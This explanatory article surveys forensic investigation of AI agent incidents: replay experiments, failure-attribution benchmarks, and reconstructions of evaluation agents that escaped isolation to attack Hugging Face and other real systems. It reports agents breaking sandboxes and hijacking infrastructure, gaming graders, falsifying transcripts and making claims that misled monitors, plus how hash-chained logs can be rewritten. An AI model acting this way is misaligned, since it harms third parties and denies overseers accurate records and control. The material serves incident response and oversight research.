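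The disk showed when somebody had installed AutoGen. The traffic showed connections to OpenAI's servers, but encryption hid the contents. Memory contained part of a model's response, but not consistently across the tasks. Walker and colleagues concluded that it was difficult to tie a piece of generated text to the machine. They also couldn't reliably tell whether a person or an agent had written a prompt.

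Logging explains much of the difference between the two studies. AutoGen's developers had withdrawn its logging function by the version that Walker and colleagues tested, whereas OpenClaw saves transcripts during normal operation. The AutoGen study also covered memory and network traffic, which Gruber and Hilgert left out. An examiner with access to a running OpenClaw machine would want to capture both, in case someone had deleted the files.

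### Identical inputs, different traces

Gruber and Hilgert held constant every setting they could control, but OpenClaw still behaved differently between runs. When they asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited `HEARTBEAT.md`, a file of tasks that it checks periodically. An examiner who looked only at the scheduled jobs might wrongly conclude that nobody had asked for a reminder.

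They give three reasons for the variation. The model's output is partly random. The context differs slightly between runs because memory and workspace files keep changing. Outside services may also give different replies at different times. The settings files, credential stores and folder layout stayed the same across runs, but what the model produced varied, including its reasoning, choice of tools and memory notes.

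A replay can differ from the original run even without a model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, used a fixed script in place of the model and a test environment in which tools failed at random. They saved 24 states partway through runs and restored five copies of each. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

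The snapshots did not record the position the random number generator had reached. Every copy therefore drew the same random numbers, but not the ones the original run had drawn at that point. Once the researchers saved and restored the position, the differences disappeared.

An analyst who checks replays only against one another would miss this kind of error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to compare an unedited replay with the original run, or with a separate reconstruction of it, and to report how often the two agree. Checking only the final scores would not have revealed the error in their test, because the scores were the same in every case. They didn't measure whether such errors would change a model's behaviour.

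For R5, the analyst has only one original output to compare with, so they should first replay the step several times with nothing removed. If the agent never proposes the email in these replays, either the email was an unlikely outcome or the restored context is wrong. In both cases, removing the help page will reveal little.

The restored context also needs the right labels for where each piece of text came from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which Chen and colleagues presented identical wrong claims either as the model's own reasoning or as text from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which models openly corrected the claims differed by 23 to 93 percentage points. If the analyst restores the help page as a user message instead of a tool result, the replay may therefore test a different situation, even if the text is identical.

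### How many replays a claim needs

Suppose the agent proposes the email in half of the replays with the help page and in none without it. The analyst runs n replays of each version and sees k emails, all with the page present. If the page made no difference, those emails could have fallen in either group, and the chance that all of them would land in the group with the page is

C(n, k) / C(2n, k),

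where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four replays of each version and two emails, this is 6/28, or about 21%.

| Replays of each version | Emails with the page | Emails without it | Chance of this split if the page is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 21% |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 9% |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.02% |

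Eight replays of each version would meet the usual 5% threshold. That is enough for a single suspect item chosen in advance, but an analyst who tests 40 items should expect about two to meet that threshold by chance. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.125% for 40 items. Twenty replays of each version would still meet this stricter threshold, but ten would not.

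Ten replays without the page that produce no email also do not show that the agent never sends one without it. If the agent sent an email in 26% of such replays, a set of ten would still contain no emails about 5% of the time. With twenty replays, the corresponding rate is 14%.

Weaker influences take many more replays to detect. If the agent sends the email in 60% of replays with the page and 40% without it, the standard formula gives about 97 replays of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% threshold. The result would also be weaker evidence that the page caused Tuesday's email. Out of 60 emails sent with the page present, about 40 would have been sent anyway, assuming the page never discourages the agent from sending one.

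Replaying a run many times accounts for randomness in the model's output, but it can't correct errors in the restored context. If a memory file is missing, even a thousand replays will only give a precise estimate of how the agent behaves without that file.

### Models that look for the faulty step

Several groups have tested whether a model can read the trace of a failed run and identify the step or agent at fault. The tests differ mainly in how their designers decided on the right answer.

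For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 OpenTelemetry traces of agents doing research or fixing software. Four annotators with software experience read the traces and marked 841 errors, recording the span, type and severity of each. Nearly 42% were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions. The agents made the errors themselves, although the researchers encouraged some by adding constraints such as limits on output length.

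The 2025 models did badly. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the span and the type right 18.3% of the time on the research traces and 5.0% on the software traces. This was partly because the traces averaged hundreds of thousands of tokens, and some were too long for any tested model to process.

In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores for a system from their company, Deepchecks. The system uses GPT-5.4 to judge each span separately, then checks the run as a whole.

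| Method | Research: span right | Research: span and type right | Software: span right | Software: span and type right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace at once (2025) | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace at once (2026) | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 in the Deepchecks system (2026) | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

Breaking up a long trace clearly helps, but the system may be less thorough than the percentages in the last row suggest. They measure precision, so missed errors don't lower them. Madvil and colleagues' F1 scores for error types, which do account for misses, were 0.547 and 0.698. GPT-5.4 is also no longer a leading model, and a newer one might do better with the whole trace.

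Who&When, another 2025 benchmark, uses failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Its labels name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. The tested models judge this from the log, without rerunning the system to see whether the correction would have worked.

*AgenTracer* (2025) describes an attempt to produce such labels by experiment. (It is not AgentTracer, the attack-tracing program by Yao and colleagues.) The researchers collected runs from six agent frameworks. They inserted faults into successful runs, and corrected steps in failed ones until they found a correction that changed the outcome. This gave them more than 2,000 labelled runs, which they used to train a small model. *AgenTracer* reports that leading models of the time were generally below 10% accurate at the task. It also reports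 that the trained model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%, though these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

Aegis, also from 2025, generates errors automatically for the same purpose. Both systems regenerate the whole run after changing it, so the steps before the inserted error may also change. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When with 12,326 failed runs, is designed to avoid this by replaying the successful part exactly before adding an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that an inserted error was kept only if it turned a success into a failure, which gives each label a causal basis. However, Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that neither Who&When Pro nor any of the similar projects they reviewed reports a measured rate of agreement between the replay and the original run.

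Researchers can also insert faults to test the monitoring of ordinary breakdowns. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) used software, placed between agents and their tools, that could cause an error, a timeout or a misdirected call. The software wrote each fault to a separate record, which served as the answer key.

*VERSE* (2026) gives a reason to keep using replay even when a model reads traces well. In its experiments on coding agents, the model identified the kind of failure far more reliably than the step where it happened. The researchers therefore tested proposed repairs by rerunning the task from a fresh copy of the project, and counted a repair only if it worked a second time.

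### Scoring a diagnosis by its repair

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) dropped the labels. In its test, agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the shop to its state before that step, checks that every earlier observation matches exactly, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue.

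The agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway, so the researchers also replay its original action as a placebo. Each version gets five attempts, and

repair score = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

If four of five attempts succeed with the new action and one of five with the original, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. Five attempts are a small sample for judging one case, but the researchers average over 62 failures. They also chose failures that the agent rarely recovered from by itself, where its average success rate was 3.5%.

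Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 recent models, at 51.3 points, but no difference between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired. These October 2026 results reflect current ability better than the 2025 scores, but they come from one simulated environment and from runs by deliberately small models.

The test also avoids the shortcut of always blaming the last step. Naagarajan and Streif, cited by Canale and Soulis, found that this shortcut was correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets. When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to act at the last step, its repair score fell by 17.1 points.

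*Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, which lets a model run code and tests while investigating failed software tasks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, its best version scored 0.833 against human judgements, while people scored 0.929 against one another. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task itself. Running code helped some models more than others.

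### More than one defensible graph

Some disagreements between investigators have no single right answer. In one *TRAIL* trace, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. Madvil and colleagues found that the annotators had assigned the error to the tool's span in two steps and to the model's span in the next two. Either choice is reasonable, because the model wrote the bad arguments and the tool failed because of them, but a program that consistently chose one would lose marks. In another trace, the annotators gave the same behaviour two labels, "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance".

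Deshpande and colleagues describe agreement between annotators as high because reviewers changed only 5% to 6% of spans in a sample of 63 traces. This rate measures how often reviewers overruled existing labels. Two people labelling the traces from scratch might well have disagreed more often.

Run 58c1 has the same problem. The email would not have exposed twelve customers if the agent had retrieved version 6 of the help page, queried only the customer on the ticket, or left the records out of the email. The Who&When rule would probably select the retrieval because it came first. A database engineer might reasonably choose the query, and a security team might choose the email call, where a policy could have stopped the exposure.

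Analysts could also draw different graphs, depending on whether they make the page a single node or give each paragraph its own, and whether they wait for ten replays or a hundred before drawing an edge from the page to the query. Wang and colleagues note that different runs can have the same graph of supporting evidence, so an analyst can't work backwards from that graph to a unique sequence of events.

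A benchmark with one accepted graph would mark some of these analysts wrong. A fairer benchmark would accept any answer in a stated set and score the location, the type of link and the supporting evidence separately. Where several steps contributed, it could also divide responsibility among them. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a way to do this by resampling steps and measuring how the outcomes change. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. The paper tests this approach only on artificial cases with known answers.

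Canale and Soulis accept any step at which a replacement action prevents the failure, so a model doesn't have to single out one step as the cause. But they acknowledge that a step where the failure can be prevented isn't necessarily the one that caused it. In run 58c1, a model could earn full marks for preventing the leak by replacing the email with a harmless reply to the customer, without identifying the help page's role.

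It seems best for investigators to settle on a specific question before drawing the graph. "Which text led the agent to choose this recipient?" has fewer possible answers than "What went wrong?", and investigators can test those answers by replaying the run.

### Honest mistakes and planted instructions

Nearly all these tests of automated investigators use accidents or faults that researchers inserted. Canale and Soulis explicitly limit theirs to honest mistakes. An investigator that scores well on these tests may not do as well on attacks.

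An accidental failure usually leaves a visible sign, such as a wrong refund or a failing test. Canale and Soulis tell the diagnosing model, before it starts, that the run failed. In run 58c1, the agent may have answered the ticket correctly. A check on the task would then pass, and nobody would ask for a diagnosis until the leaked records turned up elsewhere.

An attacker can also arrange for each step to look normal. The Deepchecks system does well on *TRAIL* partly because a model can spot a malformed call by examining it closely, but R3, R4 and R5 are well-formed calls that succeeded. The planted text might also contain instructions for the agent to record a false reason for its actions or clear its memory, as in the example from Yao and colleagues. That paper's test on successful attacks is more relevant here than the scores on accidental failures.

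Results from attack benchmarks can be a poor guide to where to search first. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs, to learn which route successful attacks took. Among the tasks they could classify, 84.9% of successful attacks arrived in responses from services rather than in local files or similar sources. But the benchmark's designers had put the planted text in a service response in 84.6% of those tasks. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, the researchers found no clear difference between the routes, so the 84.9% figure mostly reflects where the designers put the attacks.

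## Incidents reconstructed from logs

Investigators of a real incident have no known correct account to check their reconstruction against, and the records usually belong to several companies. The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine learning models and datasets. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing, but Hugging Face had been investigating for about a week before either company knew that.

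### Hugging Face's first report

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security records. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), correlating several of these signals raised the alarm. That supports the case for linking records, but the company doesn't list the signals, so readers can't tell whether one alone would have been enough.

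The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July and had access for about two days, until the company cut them off on Monday 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face doesn't say when the first alert fired or why nobody acted sooner. The only hint is that its listed improvements now include paging a responder within minutes of a serious alert on any day of the week, which suggests that this didn't happen that weekend.

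Hugging Face used language-model agents to read the full log of the intruder's actions, which contained more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. They also extracted indicators of compromise, details such as addresses that defenders can search for elsewhere. The company reports that this took hours instead of the usual days. It gives no error rate and describes no check by human analysts, so there is better evidence for the speed than for the accuracy.

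The team had first tried leading models from commercial providers. Analysing the log meant submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on the company's own machines. This also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a local model before they need one. That seems sensible for any company whose traces contain customer data.

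Hugging Face could describe what the intruder did and correctly judged that an autonomous agent framework had carried out the attack, but it couldn't identify who was behind it or which model the agents used. It suggested that the model was either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one, but it was neither. The victim's logs recorded the agents' commands but not the prompts or reasoning behind them, so a closer reading probably wouldn't have identified the model.

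### Three identifiers that linked the cases

OpenAI had two earlier chances to notice that something was wrong. Its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym agents and found that the agents were using an internal store of software packages as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

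On 5 July, a second alert led responders to evidence that someone had gained administrator-level control of the package store. The responders took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that the incident response leaders didn't understand the significance of the message board at the time. People investigated both alerts but treated each as a problem they had contained, so the delay had a different cause from the one at Hugging Face.

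After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, unusual identity-related calls inside OpenAI's research systems set off another alert. Those calls had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI found its connection to the intrusion partly by luck, while investigating something else.

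Responders found that the agents had been storing files in a user's account at an outside service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face. The company confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It had also found the same account and the hostname of OpenAI's package store.

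The companies linked their cases through shared identifiers, much as the support-desk analyst uses a message number to link the agent's email call to the gateway's delivery record. Credentials both companies had found made a connection possible, and the account and hostname made it much more convincing. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first saw the hostname, or whether anyone there could have recognised it as OpenAI's.

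According to The Decoder, at least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's recognition of its role. Counted from the 27 June alert, the gap was 23 days. OpenAI publicly disclosed the connection on 21 July.

### How later reports changed the account

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline of the intrusion on 27 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts of reconstructed actions for 9 to 13 July: 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. The total is 17,613, and about 44% of the actions took place on Saturday 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The company grouped the actions into roughly 6,280 clusters.

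Hugging Face also clarified that the whole campaign had lasted about four and a half days, while the activity inside its own systems had lasted a little over two. In a second correction, it said the agents had not hacked Modal, a cloud company. Fortune (2026) reports that they had used an unsecured program that one of Modal's customers was running there.

On 26 August, OpenAI released its technical report, and METR released its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the source of the earlier figures of roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR estimates that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

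The damage was also more extensive than first reported. Hugging Face had mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but warned that its assessment was unfinished. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. It attributes most of this to an internal research model that it never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

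Not all of the larger figures are corrections of the smaller ones. Hugging Face counted actions and METR counted messages between agents, so the 70,000 figure doesn't replace the 17,613 figure. An agent could send many messages without accessing Hugging Face, or carry out many actions without mentioning them to other agents.

When an incident appears to begin also depends on whose records an investigator reads. The first action Hugging Face recovered was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's event table lists earlier events, with agents writing an unexpected file on 20 April, posting a first message on 12 May and reaching the public internet on 8 July.

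Some of the times are hard to reconcile. Hugging Face dates the first recovered command run with root access, or full control, on an outside machine to 04:01 on 9 July. The first root access to the program on Modal that OpenAI confirmed was at 11:34 that day. If these refer to the same machine, the records differ by about seven and a half hours. OpenAI may have left out an earlier event that it couldn't confirm, but it doesn't discuss the difference in its report.

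### What the agents wanted

The victim's logs didn't show why the agents had attacked, but OpenAI's traces contained the agents' tasks and reasoning. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This is good evidence that unsolved tasks led agents to look for other ways to pass, although it doesn't isolate the effect of any one task.

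The two August reports differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to obtain solutions, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. About 700 agents were involved, so both goals could have been present. Both readings rely heavily on the agents' stated reasoning, which gives only declared links.

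Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, along with the messages, and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One classifier distinguished two kinds of cheating so poorly that they combined the categories.

The investigators also misread the name "PHASEONE". They first took it to mean a stage of one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent, usually one that, by METR's estimate, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. A graph based on the first reading would have left out one of the main coordinators.

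METR judged that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two findings may concern different copies of the record.

The table shows what each set of records contributed to the investigation.

| Records | What they established | What they left open |
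|---|---|---|
| Victim's logs, from Hugging Face | An automated intruder entered production systems and took data and credentials; the later timeline contains 17,613 actions | Which model it used, who was running it and why it attacked |
| Operator's traces, from OpenAI and METR | Which two models took part, what their tasks were, how agents shared work, and what happened before 9 July | What the agents mainly wanted from Hugging Face; a small share of the relevant activity was missing from METR's data |
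| Third-party records, as reported by OpenAI | Files in the outside account contained Hugging Face credentials; Modal confirmed that its own platform and isolation were intact | Why the agents acted; what other affected services' logs contain |

### How Anthropic found its cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Reviewers found transcripts that day suggesting that they had done so, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day, it had identified three incidents. It notified the testing partner and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, then published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

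In each test, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the internet available, so Claude could reach real systems.

- In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour, before the registry removed it.
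- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

These six runs were about one in every 23,500 reviewed. The earliest dated from April, roughly three months before anyone at Anthropic noticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either. Unlike in the Hugging Face case, the discovery came entirely from the operator's traces.

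The July search was incomplete because the AI agents Anthropic relied on to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered this in August while collecting material for an independent review by METR. One of the missed runs, from January 2026, contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed these in the second. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a very small test set, and any incident the first stage missed would not have reached Claude for review.

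### A conclusion that replay overturned

In July, Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed the systems were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements alone.

The change came partly from replays in which researchers edited the evidence shown to the models. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A false belief that the systems weren't real therefore doesn't seem enough to explain its behaviour.

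The other two models gave different results. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run, and Anthropic cited this in July as an encouraging sign. But it continued the attack in most of the replays, so the outcome of that single run was apparently luck.

The same kind of statement that misled people can also mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

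In all these investigations, people used AI models to search records they couldn't have read in time. The models are most useful for finding suspicious events that a person can then check, which fits the uneven results of automated investigators in laboratory tests. An AI reviewer's report that it found nothing is much harder to check, as the January incident shows.

### What an incident report should contain

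*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026) lists 17 elements, in three groups, that a report on a security incident involving an agent should include. The list draws on input from 23 experts from universities and industry.

The first group describes what happened during the run: the messages, the model's reasoning, the origin and version of outside data, everything the agent read or changed, and its degree of autonomy. The second covers the agent's abilities and authority, including its tools, effects on the operating system, identity, credentials, trust boundaries and the chain of delegation. The third applies when agents work together and covers their arrangement, the protocols they used and the messages between them.

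A report should describe several elements both as designed and as they occurred: the agent's intended autonomy and the autonomy it exercised, the tools available and the tools it used, and the planned and actual arrangement of agents. This would have been useful in the OpenAI case, where the design called for isolated agents but the record showed hundreds working together.

The paper focuses on attacks against agents, but Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that their description of the agent could also be used for incidents in which agents carry out the attack. They give the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as examples. The table compares the description's main elements with the companies' reports.

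| Element | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI and METR, 26 August | Anthropic, July and September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and reasoning | Missing | Short excerpts and paraphrases | Full transcript of one of seven runs |
| Data read and changed | General description | Main files, repositories and credentials, many with times | Summary for each of the first three incidents |
| Intended and actual autonomy | Actual autonomy, inferred from behaviour | Both | Both |
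| Tools available and used | Missing | Types of tool and main actions | Exact calls in the public transcript |
| Identity and delegation | Unknown | Models for the main actions; some assignments between agents | Model for each incident; no delegation |
| Messages between agents | Missing | Counts, categories and examples | None, as each agent worked alone |

Hugging Face could not have filled in most of its column, because OpenAI held the missing records. A reporting rule that applied only to victims would therefore collect little about the agents. The August reports cover most of the elements but usually only summarize them, so an outsider can't rerun a step or check a particular link. Anthropic's public transcript comes closest to what an independent analyst would need, but it covers only one run.

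Publishing everything would also be a mistake, because a list of working credentials would help the next attacker and full traces may contain personal data or trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the part it should disclose, and warn that someone could attack a company to force it to reveal confidential information in its report.

They favour broad categories over narrative text in standard reports to protect privacy. Categories would help researchers count incidents, but connecting the two investigations in July required exact credentials, an account name and a hostname. Companies need a private way to exchange such details, whatever they publish.

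The list omits how and when the incident was detected, and it has no separate entry for effects the victim has confirmed. The elements are meant to extend existing reporting schemes, which may cover these points. The paper also leaves open which elements should be compulsory. The recommendations come from expert opinion, and nobody has yet tested whether reports with all 17 elements lead to better reconstructions.

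The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which the paper warns may be too short for an attack that develops slowly. Anthropic discovered the January incident in August, by which time a company that kept its transcripts for only six months would have deleted the relevant ones.

### Six published cases

These investigations cover only six incidents: the one at Hugging Face, Anthropic's four, and one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. In the last, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online. All six happened during cybersecurity tests in which the models ran without their usual safeguards. None involved an outsider planting text to hijack a company's working agent, so they provide little evidence about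 how often incidents like run 58c1 occur or how well a support company would investigate one.

Companies also choose much of what the public learns. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate and could redact non-public information from its report. METR didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication and wasn't asked to confirm it. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar pressed Anthropic for a complete timeline and the results of its replay experiments, and criticised it for withholding information that members of Congress had requested. Anthropic's September assessment does include replay results.

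Both companies have reasons to present their failures as limited and fixable. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company built up this monitoring after the incident and gives no false-alarm rate, so the claim doesn't show how well the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar case.

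The published cases don't show how often incidents occur. Anthropic's seven runs are a minimum, since nobody knows how many others its searches missed. Its first search missed the January incident, which was discovered only because Anthropic was later assembling transcripts for METR. Most companies have published no search at all.

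## Whether a trace can be trusted, and who may read it

In the July cases, investigators learned what the agents had done from transcripts written by the operating companies' own software. METR judged that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts. Anyone who relies on a trace has to ask whether it includes every relevant event (completeness), whether anyone has changed it since it was written (integrity), and whether they are drawing the right conclusion from it (interpretation).

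A trace can pass one of these tests and fail the others. If the support agent had sent a second email through a retry routine that logged nothing, the trace of run 58c1 would be unaltered but incomplete. If someone had later changed the recipient in R5, every event would still be there, but the record would be false. An analyst could also misread a complete and accurate record and blame Okafor.

### A hash chain on three records

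Hash chains protect integrity. Each record stores the hash of the record before it, so each hash depends on everything earlier. For R3, R4 and R5,

h₁ = H(R3), h₂ = H(R4, h₁), h₃ = H(R5, h₂),

where H is the hash function. The log might look like this, with invented and much shortened hashes.

| Record | Hash of the previous record | Own hash |
|---|---|---|
| R3: retrieves the help page | none | 7c1e |
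| R4: queries the database | 7c1e | b942 |
| R5: sends the email | b942 | 05fd |

If someone deletes R4, R5 still lists b942 as the hash of its predecessor, but the record now before it is R3, whose hash is 7c1e. A program that checks the chain will report the break. The analyst learns that something is missing or altered between R3 and R5, but not what R4 contained.

Someone who can rewrite the whole log can hide the deletion. They replace b942 with 7c1e in R5 and recompute R5's hash, so the two remaining records form a valid chain. Only someone who kept the old final hash, 05fd, can tell that the log has changed. Deleting R5 is even easier, because no later record refers to it.

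The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent had sent the second email without logging it, the software would still have written the same three records with the same three hashes. Zhao (2026) gives a short proof of this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, using the claim that every email the agent sent had approval and two possible histories. In the first, the claim is true. In the second, the agent also sent an unapproved email and didn't log it. The agent's log is identical in both, so any rule that reads only that log must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't help, because the missing email doesn't change any signed record.

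In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a prototype and measured some of these gaps on simulated logs of 10,000 events. A plain hash chain detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried, missing only changes to the last record. It detected every reordering but no forks, where an operator keeps two valid histories and shows them to different people. Combining the hashes of each batch of 100 records into a single committed hash also protected the last record, and publishing those batch hashes outside the company exposed the forks.

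The results mostly confirm what the design implies. After changing a record, an intruder in control of the machine would rebuild the later hashes, but the simulated attacker apparently didn't.

### Signatures, outside witnesses and attestation

A digital signature shows that the holder of a certain key approved a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. If the key is on the agent's own machine, an intruder who takes over the machine can sign false records. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that their recorder can protect records made before a takeover but can't guarantee that later ones are true.

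A company can guard against a rewritten log by storing the log's latest hash outside the company, for example with a timestamping service or in a public append-only log or blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log within the same trust domain still requires people to trust the operator.

The prototype published its batch hashes to a blockchain. Recording took a median of 48 microseconds per event. At projected fees, publishing hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, an agent would fill a batch in 100 seconds, so an intruder could rewrite up to 100 seconds of events before their hash became public.

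Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a blockchain for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party. They think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits, which seems right for a support desk. They didn't test their system against the cheaper alternatives, and their check on real agent traces covered only five runs with 38 events.

An outsider who holds hashes can expose changes to the log but not omissions from it. Finding an omission requires a separate record of what the agent did, written by something the agent doesn't control, such as the mail gateway's delivery log. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that tells its clients "a person approves every external email". Before looking at any records, the auditor narrows this to a checkable claim: in March, every external email with an attachment fell within a grant that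 named the recipient and the file and that a person had approved beforehand. The auditor then compares the agent's log with those of the mail gateway and the authorisation server, which issues the grants.

| Email | What the records contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three logs agree, and the server recorded the approval before delivery | Met the policy |
| tx-23 | The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no grant | Broke the policy |
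| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway delivered it, but the agent's signed log, which passes verification, lists only three | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 alone disproves the firm's claim about March. To support the claim, the firm would need a matching grant for every delivery. The confirmation in the chat interface doesn't count, because the agent's own software wrote it and nothing independent ties it to that recipient and file. The fourth email looks suspicious, but a person may have sent it from the same account, so it doesn't prove that the agent hid anything.

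Zhao made up the case as a teaching example and hasn't tested the method. *Hearsay* (2026), a preprint that Zhao cites, provides a little experimental support. It introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the contrast is what the proof predicts.

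Attestation lets outsiders check whether the company may have altered the logging software itself. A protected area of the processor measures the code it is running and signs the result, and an outsider compares that measurement with a published version. If every tool call must pass through an attested gateway, the company can't quietly switch off the logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe this as future work and note that a stolen attestation key would defeat it.

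Hash chains, signatures and timestamps are well established elsewhere but seem to be rare in agents. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident or attested traces.

### HANSARD

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) is a design for systems of several agents, based on the assumption that "the record is produced by the suspects". It considers three adversaries:

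- An outside attacker plants text in what the agents read, without touching the logging system.
- An agent expects an investigation and acts accordingly, for example by giving innocent-sounding reasons or passing influence through harmless-looking intermediaries.
- Someone who controls part of the logging system omits, reorders or invents entries.

Recorders capture activity at five points that an agent must pass through to act: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes, and delegation. The recorders are ordinary programs rather than agents, so they can't follow instructions in the text they record. They keep their signing keys in protected hardware and publish their hashes continuously.

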